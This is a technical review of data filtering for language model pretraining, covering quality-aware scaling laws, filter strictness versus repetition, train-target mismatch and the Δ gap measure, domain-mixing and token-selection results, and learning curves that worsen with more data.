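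Longer training does shrink the advantage of filtering. Mizrahi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of RefinedWeb text, and it averaged 56.0% on the ten benchmarks. The same model averaged 61.0% when trained on the top 10% of RefinedWeb, as ranked by DCLM-Baseline's classifier. After ten times as much training, the scores were 63.3% without filtering and 64.8% with it.

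### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put the trade-off between quality and quantity into a single formula:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^g) + E

Here, as in Hoffmann, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Q is the quality of the corpus, between 0 and 1. In the experiments it is the share of intact documents, so a corpus with a quarter of its documents corrupted has Q = 0.75. The exponent g measures how sensitive the model is to quality. The formula is based on the idea that a noisy corpus carries as much information as a smaller clean one.

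They estimated the constants from 63 training runs of a small language model on C4 text. The runs covered three amounts of text (100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens) and seven levels of quality from 1 to 0.5, with three runs for each combination. To corrupt a document, they replaced half of its tokens with random ones. The best fit was b = 0.396 and g = 0.401. For a second set of runs, on English-to-German translation, it was b = 0.250 and g = 0.173.

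The ratio of the two exponents shows how much a corrupted document is worth. D^b Q^g equals (D × Q^(g/b))^b, so a corpus of quality Q is as useful as Q^(g/b) times as many clean tokens. For language modelling g/b is 1.01, so the corpus is no more useful than its intact documents alone. For translation g/b is 0.69. With half of the sentence pairs corrupted, the translation corpus is worth 62% of a clean one, so the damaged pairs keep about a quarter of their value. Subramanyam and colleagues' conclusion from the low value of g, that models resist corruption, therefore holds only for translation.

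Suppose a filter removes every corrupted document, bringing Q to 1, and keeps a fraction f of the tokens. Whether the filter helps depends on how much text the developer has.

When enough text remains after filtering to fill the training budget, the filtered and unfiltered runs use the same number of tokens and differ only in Q. Raising Q always lowers the loss. For 1 billion tokens and the language-modelling constants, the data term is 0.52 nats if half of the documents are corrupted and 0.39 nats if none are.

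If the developer can train on the whole pool once, the choice is between D tokens of quality Q and fD tokens of quality 1. The filter wins if

f^b > Q^g.

For language modelling, b and g are almost equal, so the condition is roughly f > Q. A perfect filter keeps exactly the intact documents, so f equals Q and the result is a tie. A real filter also discards some good documents and loses. RefinedWeb's rules keep 13% of the crawl, so in a single pass over everything they would win only if the crawl's quality were below about 0.13. DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1% and would need a quality below about 0.02.

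Most budgets lie between these two cases. Suppose a pool has 100 billion tokens, half of them corrupted, and a filter keeps 40 billion clean ones. Under this law, the filtered run is better until the unfiltered run has processed 80 billion tokens.

E, the floor of the loss, does not depend on Q. As D grows, the data term shrinks towards zero whatever the quality, so filtering can reduce the data needed but cannot lower the best attainable loss. Subramanyam and colleagues checked this by plotting the extra loss from corruption at each corpus size. The points fell close to straight lines through zero, as expected if the floor is constant. But they tested only one model size per task, never lowered quality below 0.5, and corrupted the data at random. A corpus that repeats the same false statements could behave differently.

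### Repeating good pages or admitting worse ones

The quality-aware law assumes a single pass over the data, but a developer whose filtered text runs out can also repeat it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared repeating filtered text with loosening the filter, using the RefinedWeb text and its top 10% by classifier score, which is DCLM-Baseline. At every budget tested, ten passes over the top 10% gave higher benchmark scores than one pass over the full RefinedWeb text, with the same number of tokens processed.

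The result depends on weight decay. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens, averaged 0.550 over 22 tasks after one pass over DCLM-Baseline text. Ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 when Fang and colleagues doubled it. They recommend raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes.

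How many times a model can usefully repeat high-quality text depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. A small model trained for a long time benefits more from high-quality text than a larger model trained on the same number of tokens, and can repeat it more often before a single pass over a less strictly filtered corpus becomes the better choice. Developers who overtrain small models therefore have a second reason to filter strictly.

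Fang and colleagues expect the advantage of filtering to disappear when data is much scarcer than compute. A few passes over RefinedWeb would then probably beat very many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues' main comparison is an extreme case, with thousands of passes over only 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

A developer can also repeat the best pages more often than the rest. Fang and colleagues ranked the pages of DCLM-Baseline by classifier score and by how many near-copies each had in the crawl, taking the worse of the two ranks. They counted near-copies because pages with many of them were better on average. Keeping only pages with more than seven near-copies, one copy of each, discarded over 96% of the documents and still gave about the same average score as a random sample. When they had only about twice as much text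 as they needed, the best method was to include the top pages several times and lower-ranked ones once or not at all. This softer filter wastes less text than a single cut-off.

### Filtering changes the exponents too

The quality-aware law also makes the simplifying assumption that b is the same at every level of quality. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this assumption holds for real filters. They started with 3 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl and made 23 versions of it. They filtered 14 of these, often with several filters in sequence, keeping as little as 1% of the text. For the other nine, they used a language model to rewrite some or all of the pages. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, each for a single epoch, and fitted Hoffmann's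 law to each version separately.

The data term was 1,537/D^0.23 for the lightly filtered starting corpus and 157/D^0.16 after offensive pages, badly formatted pages and exact duplicates were removed. The smaller coefficient lowers the loss at a given number of tokens, but the smaller exponent means that additional tokens help less. On these two terms alone, the lightly filtered corpus would not catch up until around 100 trillion tokens, although small errors in the exponents could shift that figure a hundredfold.

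Curves for different filters often cross, so the ranking of filters in a small experiment may not hold in a large one. The ranking also depends on whether compute, text or model size is fixed. Ardalani and colleagues measured the loss on 16 other kinds of English text, and the filter rankings based on the fitted constants agreed only moderately from one kind to the next, with rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

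Deduplication was the clearest success. Removing exact copies cut the text by 17% and the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 100. The factor is so large because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In these fits, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.11, so lowering it by 10% takes 2.6 times as much compute. Keeping only pages with a high PageRank, Google's original measure of how well linked a page is, did not beat the unfiltered baseline.

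The fitted floors also differ, from 0.05 to 0.50 nats in the main comparison. These values are too low to be the real unavoidable loss of English text, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69, so the differences don't contradict Subramanyam and colleagues. An appendix addresses how these fits tend to push the floor towards zero. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering changes how fast models improve, but it doesn't reliably show where the improvement ends.

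### What a quality classifier selects

Most strict filters end with a quality classifier, which is usually thought to work by finding pages that resemble a reference collection. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller shares of a web corpus, using several different reference collections. Accuracy on a set of school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the reference collection usually fell and then rose, and with the strictest filters, some models predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole corpus.

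An ideal classifier ranks a page by the probability of finding it in the reference collection divided by the probability of finding it in the crawl. A page can therefore score well because it is very unlike ordinary web text, even if it is not typical of the reference collection. The strictest filters keep pages that resemble only the part of the collection least like the crawl.

Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The top-scoring part was also closest to the science questions, which explains why the benchmark score rose while the average loss did not fall.

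Strictly filtered text can even train a better model than the reference collection used to filter it. The team used a classifier to select the top 20% of the crawl as a new reference collection, then trained a second classifier on that collection and kept only the top 1% of the crawl. A model trained on that 1% answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference collection. Neither model had to repeat any text during training.

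However, a filter can raise a model's scores on the benchmarks it targets without raising them on others. The filter that Mizrahi and colleagues aimed at ten benchmarks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on those ten from 63.3% to 66.5%. On 39 other benchmarks, the model scored 44.2% with or without the filter, and 46.3% with DCLM-Baseline's classifier.

### Strict filters for mathematics, broad filters for facts

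How strictly a developer should filter also depends on the skill they want the model to have. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon measured this in *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026). Three classifiers had together sorted their web corpus into 200 quality levels, and they worked mostly with levels 191 to 199, just below the top. They labelled each page for properties including the education it assumes, the depth of its reasoning and how quickly it goes out of date. They then built twelve filters from combinations of these labels, trained models on up to 57 billion tokens and measured the loss on correct answers to test questions.

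The best filter overall kept 10.3% of the text. It required some educational content, at least moderate reasoning and information that does not go out of date. At the largest budget, it lowered the loss on mathematics problems by 18% compared with the unfiltered text of the same levels, and by 11% compared with the top level. On programming tasks it beat the top level by about 14%. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly worse than the one trained on the top level on MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to biology.

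Among the twelve filters, stricter ones generally did better on mathematics and broader ones did better on MMLU. Two strict filters that selected pages on applying procedures made MMLU loss more than 5% worse than no filter did. A page about a country's tax law or regional history teaches little arithmetic but may contain the answer to an exam question, and strict filters remove many such pages. Varshney and colleagues suggest using broad filters early in training for knowledge and strict ones later for reasoning, but they did not test this schedule.

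### Current developer practice

Most pipelines for Common Crawl have the same basic design and differ mainly in how much they remove, according to *FLUX* (2026), which introduces another one. Large developers seldom publish their thresholds. Fang and colleagues complain that the makers of leading models say little about their filtering, which makes it hard to know whether findings from open corpora apply to those models.

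Public figures suggest that developers filter very strictly. Varshney and colleagues describe the top of 200 levels as the main source of web text in conventional production mixes, with lower levels getting less weight or none. If the levels hold about equal amounts of text, as their reported sizes suggest, the top one is about 0.5% of the corpus.

Filters this strict soon leave a large developer short of text. Mizrahi and colleagues calculate that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. To get more text, Nvidia had a language model rewrite pages, once for the lowest quality tier and in five different styles for the highest. The rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens. Ardalani and colleagues consistently got better models from mixtures of rewritten and original pages than from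 either kind alone, although the best proportion changed with the amount of compute.

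## The case that filtering changes the end result only when training and target differ

Most of the experiments in the previous section compare corpora at one training budget, so they can't show whether a filter produces a better final model or only reaches the same quality sooner. In Mizrahi and colleagues' comparison on RefinedWeb, the filter's lead shrank with longer training, and even more training might have eliminated it.

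In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish advancement, which raises the best performance a model can reach, from acceleration, which reaches the same performance faster. They argue that advancement requires a mismatch between the training text and the target, and that data selection must be able to reduce it. If there is no mismatch, the unfiltered corpus already leads to the best model available, and filtering can only reduce the amount of training needed.

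The idea appeared before its current names did, in *On the Complementarity of Data Selection and Fine Tuning for Domain Adaptation* (2021), which treats data selection for English-to-German translation as a way to speed up training, by a factor of about 3.5 at 50,000 steps. The paper also raises the possibility that selection gives small, well-trained models a benefit that longer pretraining never could, either because the data is noisy or because the model has too little capacity.

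### What counts as a better end result

Let w be an allocation, a rule for how much training each part of the data gets. A filter is an allocation made of zeros and ones. Let err(w, α) be the model's error on the target after training on a budget of α examples, and let err(w, ∞) be the value that this error approaches as the budget grows without limit. The baseline w₀ keeps everything, or gives every source an equal share. Then:

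- w provides advancement if err(w, ∞) < err(w₀, ∞).
- w provides acceleration at an error level ε if it reaches ε with fewer examples than w₀ needs.

One allocation can produce both acceleration and advancement. On a plot of error against budget, acceleration moves the curve to the left, and advancement lowers the level at which it flattens out. The quality-aware scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues has a fixed floor, so it allows only acceleration.

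Wang and colleagues' definition assumes unlimited data in the limit, so a filter that keeps only 2% of the text still leaves an unlimited supply, and discarding pages does no lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues' L∗ instead fixes the dataset and lets only the computation grow. This is much less favorable to filters, because the discarded 98% can't be replaced.

### A student with two teachers

Wang and colleagues first work out their claim for the perceptron, a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. A perceptron multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. In the standard textbook problem, a fixed "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron trains on the labelled examples. The student's error rate is the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180 degrees, so a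 student that is 36 degrees off misclassifies 20% of inputs.

To create a gap between training and target, they take the training labels from one teacher and the target labels from another, at an angle φ to the first. Their filter uses the target teacher to select examples but never corrects their labels. It favours examples near the target teacher's boundary between yes and no, and penalises those whose training label contradicts the target teacher.

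When the angle φ between the training and target teachers is zero, moderate filtering only matches the accuracy of the full set, and harsh filtering does worse. When the teachers differ, a student trained on everything copies the training teacher, so its error on the target is φ/π, with φ in radians. If the filter removes every example on which the teachers disagree, any student between them gets all the remaining examples right. Training picks the student with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the teachers, so the error falls to φ/2π. For teachers 36 degrees apart, the filter cuts the final error from 20% to 10%. Some error remains because the filter removes wrong labels without supplying the correct ones.

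This gain disappears with enough data if the filter lets through even a narrow band of contradictory examples next to the target's boundary. The student has to fit those examples too, so its error goes back to φ/π. This is partly an artefact of requiring the student to fit every example exactly.

The version for mixing has two domains, each with its own teacher, and one student that must learn both. The teachers are at right angles, so they disagree on half of all inputs. Wang and colleagues make one domain harder to learn by adding irrelevant variation to its inputs. If the target weights the domains equally, extra examples from the harder domain help when data is scarce, but this advantage disappears as the data grows. In the limit, the best training mixture has the same proportions as the target, whichever domain is harder.

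Both gaps are conditional shifts, because the teachers give different answers to the same input. A linear student cannot learn a separate answer for each source.

### Why no selection beats the full set without a gap

The negative half of the claim doesn't depend on perceptrons. Write R_train(θ) for the expected loss of a model θ on the unfiltered training distribution, and R_target(θ) for its expected loss on the target. If there is no gap, these are the same function. Let θ_full be the model that minimises R_train, which is the model that training on everything finds in the limit. Let θ_sel be the model that results from any selection or reweighting of the data. Then

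R_target(θ_full) = R_train(θ_full) ≤ R_train(θ_sel) = R_target(θ_sel).

The equalities hold because training and target do not differ, and the inequality holds because θ_full has the lowest R_train of any model. So no selection can produce a better model than the full set does. The argument works for models of any size, but it assumes unlimited data and a training procedure that finds the best model in its family.

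With limited data, a subset can win even without a gap. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied models with a fixed number of parameters and a growing sample of n examples, from which a rule selects some. The expected test loss is then approximately

R∗ + ρ/n,

where R∗ is the loss of the best model in the family and ρ depends on the selection rule. They proved that leaving out a few well-chosen examples can lower ρ if the model family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the process that produced the data. For the well-specified models they analysed (generalised linear models, such as logistic regression), the full sample is always at least as good. They also saw the effect in practice: a logistic regression that classified images made fewer errors after training on a selected part of about 34,000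 images than after training on all of them.

The selection rule changes ρ but not R∗, so its advantage shrinks as the sample grows. A rule that lowers ρ by 10% reaches any given loss from a pool 10% smaller, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The formula holds only if the same model is best on both the selected data and the full data. Otherwise the filter creates a gap between training and target, and the resulting error remains however much data the developer collects.

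Limited computation allows another exception, at least in principle. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The proof constructs a family of yes-or-no functions on strings of n bits, each with its own secret key. On random inputs, the answers look like coin flips to any learner with a realistic amount of time. On n special inputs, the answers are the bits of the key. A learner that trains only on the special inputs soon has the whole key and can compute the function everywhere, but one that trains on random inputs, like those in the test, practically never sees a special one, since there are only 100 among about 10^30 inputs when n = 100.

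A learner with limited time therefore does not always do best with training data that matches the target. A filter couldn't use this example, however, because a pool drawn from the target would have to be astronomically large to contain the special inputs. Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

### Measuring the gap before filtering

Nobody can directly observe the distribution behind a corpus, so Wang and colleagues propose a number, Δ, that a developer can calculate from an ordinary training run before filtering any data. If the training text matches the target, a model should predict the target about as well as it predicts the text it trained on.

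The calculation starts with a baseline model that has completed part of its training on the unfiltered data. The developer measures its loss on the target and on training text it has already seen. If the target has several domains, the developer matches each target domain j with the corresponding training domains and calculates

d_j = (weight of j in the target) × (target loss on j) − (training share × training loss, summed over the matching domains).

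Some text is harder to predict than other text for any model, so d_j can be large without a gap, or small despite one. To correct for this, the developer calculates the same d_j with a reference model that has not trained on the baseline's data, and subtracts it:

Δ = sum over j of |d_j(baseline) − d_j(reference)|.

Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.9 on a single-domain target and 3.5 on its training text, a difference of 0.4. If the reference model's losses on the same two texts are 3.7 and 3.4, then 0.3 of the difference comes from the target text being harder, and Δ is the remaining 0.1.

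Because Δ is never exactly zero, the developer also needs to know what value it takes when there is no gap. Wang and colleagues trained several baselines with different random seeds and used held-out text from the training distribution as the target. They treat a measured Δ as evidence of a gap if it is more than three standard deviations above the average Δ of these runs.

Δ has to be compared with a no-gap value from the same point in training. In their no-gap runs on a mixture of text domains, Δ was 0.003 after a tenth of the training budget and 0.076 after half of it, with a standard deviation of 0.001 at both points. A developer who compared a late Δ with an early no-gap value would therefore find a gap even if there were none.

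The reference model is another weak point. The mixture experiments used Pythia-160M, whose training corpus draws on several of the same sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. The model may therefore have trained on some of the same documents, which the method is supposed to rule out.

### Mixing domains

An earlier result in *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) partly motivated Wang and colleagues. *Aioli* tested methods for choosing how much of each domain to include in a training set. On SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus with seven domains, no existing method consistently beat giving each domain an equal share. Some did worse by up to 6.9 points of perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

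They attributed the failures to poor estimates of how training on one domain changes the loss on another. Their own method, Aioli, estimates these effects during training. It beat equal shares on all six of their datasets, but only by 0.27 points on average. Wang and colleagues argue that there was little to gain because the models were judged on an equally weighted average of the same domains.

To test this, they trained models with 160 million parameters in three settings, running each experiment five times. In the first, the corpus had 6 billion tokens and the target weighted all seven domains equally. In the second, they held out the Common Crawl domain as the target and trained on the other six. In the third, they cut the corpus to 300 million tokens, so that equal shares forced the models to repeat small domains such as arXiv and Wikipedia many times. The table gives final perplexities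 for equal shares and for five methods that optimise the mixture, including Aioli and their own method, TANDEM.

| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Five optimised mixtures | TANDEM's gain, 160 million parameters | TANDEM's gain, 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training matches target | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Common Crawl held out | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 | 8.95 | 5.31 |
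| Small corpus, repeated domains | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 | 2.58 | 2.29 |

When training and target data matched, one of the methods was 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but the lead vanished by the end. With Common Crawl as the target, every method kept a large lead to the end, about 0.2 nats of loss. The improvement is plausible because C4, one of the six remaining domains, is a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. The optimised mixtures gave more weight to text like the target.

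The small-corpus result fits the theory less well. The target was an equal mixture of the same seven domains, so by the formal definition there was no gap between training and target. The methods corrected overfitting to repeated text, which unlimited data would also remove. The models used a weight decay of only 0.01, and Kim and colleagues found that models trained on repeated data need far more, so stronger regularisation might have removed part of the gain.

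The table also shows that a setting with a larger Δ doesn't always have a larger gain. The small corpus had the largest Δ, but TANDEM's gain there was less than a third of its gain on held-out Common Crawl at 160 million parameters.

### Selecting text for a maths target

In the selection experiments, Wang and colleagues changed only the target. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. With the selection methods, the model trained on 60% of those tokens.

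Two of the methods use the target to choose tokens. RHO-1 compares the model's loss on each token with the loss of a reference model trained on target text, and keeps the tokens with the largest difference. The current model still predicts these tokens badly, but a model that has learned the target should find them easy. BLADE, the group's own method, works similarly but updates the reference model during training.

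One target, held-out text from OpenWebMath, gives a Δ of 0.016. The other, a blend of MetaMath and MAmmoTH, two sets of maths problems with worked solutions, gives a Δ of 0.158. The table shows the average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks and the loss on each target.

| Training data | Accuracy, OpenWebMath target | Loss, OpenWebMath target | Accuracy, shifted target | Loss, shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
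| All 5 billion tokens | 17.21% | 1.70 | 17.21% | 1.14 |
| Random 60% | 16.38% | 1.73 | 16.38% | 1.13 |
| RHO-1's 60% | 14.49% | 1.78 | 27.06% | 0.59 |
| BLADE's 60% | 17.54% | 1.73 | 31.31% | 0.45 |

With OpenWebMath as the target, the full set had the lowest loss, and BLADE's small lead in accuracy was within the variation between runs. With the shifted target, both methods improved accuracy greatly. Three other methods that choose data without using the target scored below random selection.

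The benchmarks were the same under both targets, and OpenWebMath's pages never closely matched them. "No gap" in the first two columns therefore refers only to the target text, so the loss is the fairer test of the theory there. RHO-1 and BLADE had plenty of room to improve the benchmark scores in both cases, but could do so only when their target resembled the benchmarks. A developer who chooses the wrong target can be reassured by a small Δ and miss a large gain.

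They also blended the two targets in different proportions. As the share of worked problems rose, Δ rose from 0.016 to 0.158 and BLADE's gain over the full set rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points. At one intermediate blend, Δ was 0.069 and the gain was 10.4 points, whereas in the mixture experiments a larger Δ of 0.076 came with no gap. A value of Δ therefore means little outside its own set of experiments.

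The effect also appears in larger models. *BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar maths target with two older Meta models and averaged scores over nine benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 33.8% after training on all the tokens, 41.1% with RHO-1 and 43.8% with BLADE. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 43.7%, 52.5% and 54.4%, respectively. These runs show that selection can help larger models, but without a matching test on an unshifted target, they don't show whether it helps only when training and target differ.

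BLADE doesn't save time, either. On TinyLlama it took 494 minutes, against 315 for training on everything, because the reference model needs training too. Neither BLADE paper compares selection with training on the worked problems directly, which might give the same improvement with less compute.

### How far the experiments support the claim

When the training data and target differ, filtering can improve the model only if the corpus contains text that can correct the gap and the filter selects that text. For example, filtering can't add worked solutions to a corpus that has none.

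A small Δ doesn't prove that there is no gap. Very different distributions can produce similar average losses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. This is likely to happen with false statements. If every document that named the capital of France gave the wrong city, the error would affect a tiny share of the corpus's tokens and barely change the average loss, but the model would still learn the wrong answer.

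The experiments are also far from the limit the theory describes. At the batch size and text length Wang and colleagues list, each mixture run covers about 655 million tokens. That is four per parameter for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one, far below the 20 in Hoffmann's recipe. A gain that lasts to the end of such a short run may still be acceleration.

There is some evidence that filtering helps larger models less. In the experiment with Common Crawl held out, TANDEM's gain fell from 0.20 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.14 at 1.1 billion, but two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep falling. In the BLADE experiments, the gain over training on everything did not shrink with size. It was 10.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 10.7 at 13 billion, although those models also trained only briefly on the new text.

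### The raw pool had a gap and still won

None of these experiments used a raw crawl. SlimPajama and OpenWebMath had both been heavily cleaned, so the baseline that Wang and colleagues call uncurated was already filtered text. The obvious test of their claim is the comparison by Mohri and colleagues, where the gap was large, because the test texts were clean English prose and most of the pool failed the English filter.

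Once the models were large enough, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results than any of the filters, even though the filters had removed much of that mismatch. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a mismatch is necessary for filtering to help but not sufficient. Knowing that a mismatch exists, or even measuring it, therefore isn't enough to decide whether to filter.

One possible explanation is that the pool was finite, and the better match didn't make up for the text that the filters discarded. If so, filters should do better on larger pools, where enough clean text remains. Another is that the perceptron's two teachers gave different answers to the same input, while most of the text the filters removed was on other subjects or in other languages. A large enough model may be able to learn such text without harming its English. In that case, a larger pool won't help the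 filters unless the discarded pages contain wrong answers.

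## Whether more data from the same source can make a model worse

When the training data and the target have the same distribution, no way of filtering the data beats using all of it, but the proof of this assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, adding random examples from the same source can raise a model's average error, even when the data contains no junk and matches the target. If this happened to large language models, a developer could improve one by deleting pages at random.

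A learning curve shows the expected error of a training method against the number of examples it trains on. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, define it as

R̄(n) = E[R(A(Sₙ))].

Sₙ is a random sample of n examples, A is the training method, R is the resulting model's error on the source as a whole, and E is the average over all samples of that size. The average matters because one unlucky batch can always make a particular model worse. The curve is monotone if R̄(n+1) is never larger than R̄(n). Loog and Viering found several textbooks and papers that assume the curve is monotone, but this is false for many standard methods.

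### Peaking

As a training set grows, a model's error can rise to a peak when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, then fall again. Researchers first saw this in a linear classifier in 1989. The same instability can make error peak as model size grows, a pattern now called double descent. A peak can occur even when the model is well-specified, meaning that the model family includes the process that generated the data.

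*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) isolates the effect in a very simple setting. Each output is a weighted sum of d independent, normally distributed inputs, plus noise of variance σ². Training finds the weights that fit the examples best, and takes the smallest such weights if there is a choice. Let S be the sum of the squared true weights. The expected error beyond the noise itself is then

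(1 − n/d) S + σ² n/(d − n − 1) if n < d − 1,

σ² d/(n − d − 1) if n > d + 1.

In the upper formula, the first term is the error from what the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The second is the error from fitting noise, and it rises sharply as n approaches d. When n = d, only one set of weights fits every example, noise included, and those weights are often very large. The table gives the error for d = 100, S = 1 and σ² = 0.1. The last column closely approximates the error on the same problem with the best amount of weight decay.

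| Examples | Error without weight decay | Error with the best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 98 | 9.82 | 0.28 |
| 110 | 1.11 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without weight decay, going from 50 examples to 98 multiplies the error by 16. With the best weight decay, this peak in the error disappears. Loog and Viering report a proof of this for inputs of this kind, but warn that the weight decay has to be tuned carefully.

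### A dip worked through with numbers

In dipping, the error reaches its minimum at a finite sample size, then rises and never returns to that minimum, however much data is added. Loog and Viering say that dipping requires both a misspecified model and a training objective that differs from the measure of success. Classifiers often meet the second condition because the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother substitute, such as squared loss.

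More data from the same source can make a model worse, even in a problem with a single input variable. Suppose that 80% of examples have input 1 and label +1, 19% have input 1 and label −1, and 1% have input 1,000 and label −1. The model multiplies the input by a slope w and predicts the sign of the result. Both inputs are positive, so a positive slope always predicts +1 and is wrong on 20% of examples, while a negative slope is wrong on 80%. No slope gives different predictions for the two inputs, so the model is misspecified.

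Training picks the slope with the lowest squared loss. If the sample has a, b and c examples of the three kinds, that slope is

w = (a − b − 1,000c) / (a + b + 1,000,000c).

A single example with input 1,000 outweighs nearly a thousand ordinary ones. A small sample probably contains no such example, so the majority label among the ordinary examples determines the sign, usually correctly. The probability that a sample of n examples contains none is 0.99ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.

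| Examples | Expected error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 26% |
| 25 | 33% |
| 99 | 58% |
| 301 | 77% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

Seven examples are better than any larger number. The expected squared loss, which training minimizes, still falls from about 9,900 with one example to 0.99 with unlimited data.

Removing either condition removes the dip. If training chose the sign that made fewer mistakes on the sample, the error would approach 20%. If the model could give each input its own answer, the error would approach 19%, even with squared loss. The mismatch between the loss and the error rate can cause far more mistakes than in this example. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves that, for any convex substitute loss, there are problems that some linear classifier solves almost perfectly but on which the one that minimises the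 loss is almost always wrong.

### Rising error when the loss matches

Error can also rise with more data when training minimises the same loss used to judge the model. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, fitted a line through the origin to data with only two possible points. Nearly every example has input 0.1 and output 1, but one in 100,000 has input 1 and output 1, and no line through the origin passes through both points.

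With one example, the fitted slope is almost certainly 10, which fits the common point perfectly, and the expected squared loss is 0.00082. With 100 examples, the sample is more likely to include the rare point, which lowers the slope to about 5.5 when included, and the expected loss is 24% higher, at 0.00101. It falls back to about 0.00081 only with much more data. *Explaining two strange learning curves* attributes the rise to growing variance, meaning that the fitted line differs more from sample to sample, and attributes that variance to the mismatch between the model and the data.

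Loog and colleagues proved that linear models trained with squared, absolute or hinge loss can get worse with more data from the same source. The rise in error can occur at any sample size, so it is not a form of peaking. Regularisation does not reliably prevent it. In one of their examples, error never rose with more data until they added a small penalty on large weights.

Maximum likelihood is the case closest to language models, which are trained by minimising the average negative log-probability of the training text. Loog and colleagues showed that when maximum likelihood is used to estimate the variance of a normal distribution from data that are not normal, more data can raise the expected loss. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that more data never raises the expected loss when the data are normal. By their formula,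 the expected KL divergence is 0.82 nats with 3 examples, 0.073 with 10 and 0.0052 with 100, and each example helps less than the one before. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, and an unreleased variant of it found the proofs.

Their results cover normal and gamma distributions, which are much simpler than a transformer. Some methods can also get worse with more data even when the model is well-specified. Loog and Viering describe a learner that starts by correctly assuming a coin is fair. After one flip, the standard Bayesian update moves its estimate to one-third or two-thirds, and its expected loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75. Any regularisation that starts a model near the right answer can have this effect.

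### How often it happens on real data

Loog and Viering say many practitioners dismiss these cases as artificial. To test this view, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained more than 20 standard methods on 72 tabular datasets, with 25 repeats for each curve. About 11% of the curves were significantly non-monotone. Dipping appeared in 7.1% of all curves and peaking in 4.4%. The test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the figure for peaking is weak evidence by itself.

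The share of learning curves that were non-monotone or improved unevenly was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all inputs on a standard scale largely fixed the problem for neural networks. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so they can't say how many of the failures careful tuning would remove. They also warn that some apparent dips might recover on larger datasets.

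### Methods that guarantee improvement

The simplest protection is to keep the old model unless the new one is clearly better. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, turned this into a procedure that works with any classifier. After each batch of data, it trains a new model and compares it with the current best on held-out examples. It switches only if the new model is significantly better in a statistical test with false-alarm rate α. The chosen model then never gets worse over n batches, with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ.

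The guarantee weakens quickly as batches are added. With α = 0.05 and 40 batches, the values used on a standard set of handwritten digits, it is only 13%. A 95% guarantee would need an α of about 0.0013. The procedure did much better in practice, and fewer than 1% of its decisions on the digits made the model worse. With small held-out sets, however, the test can't detect small gains, so the procedure keeps an old model indefinitely.

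The wrapper achieves monotonicity by leaving out some of the data, so for a language model it would amount to a filter. Mohri and colleagues' L∗ does not allow this, because every run uses the whole dataset.

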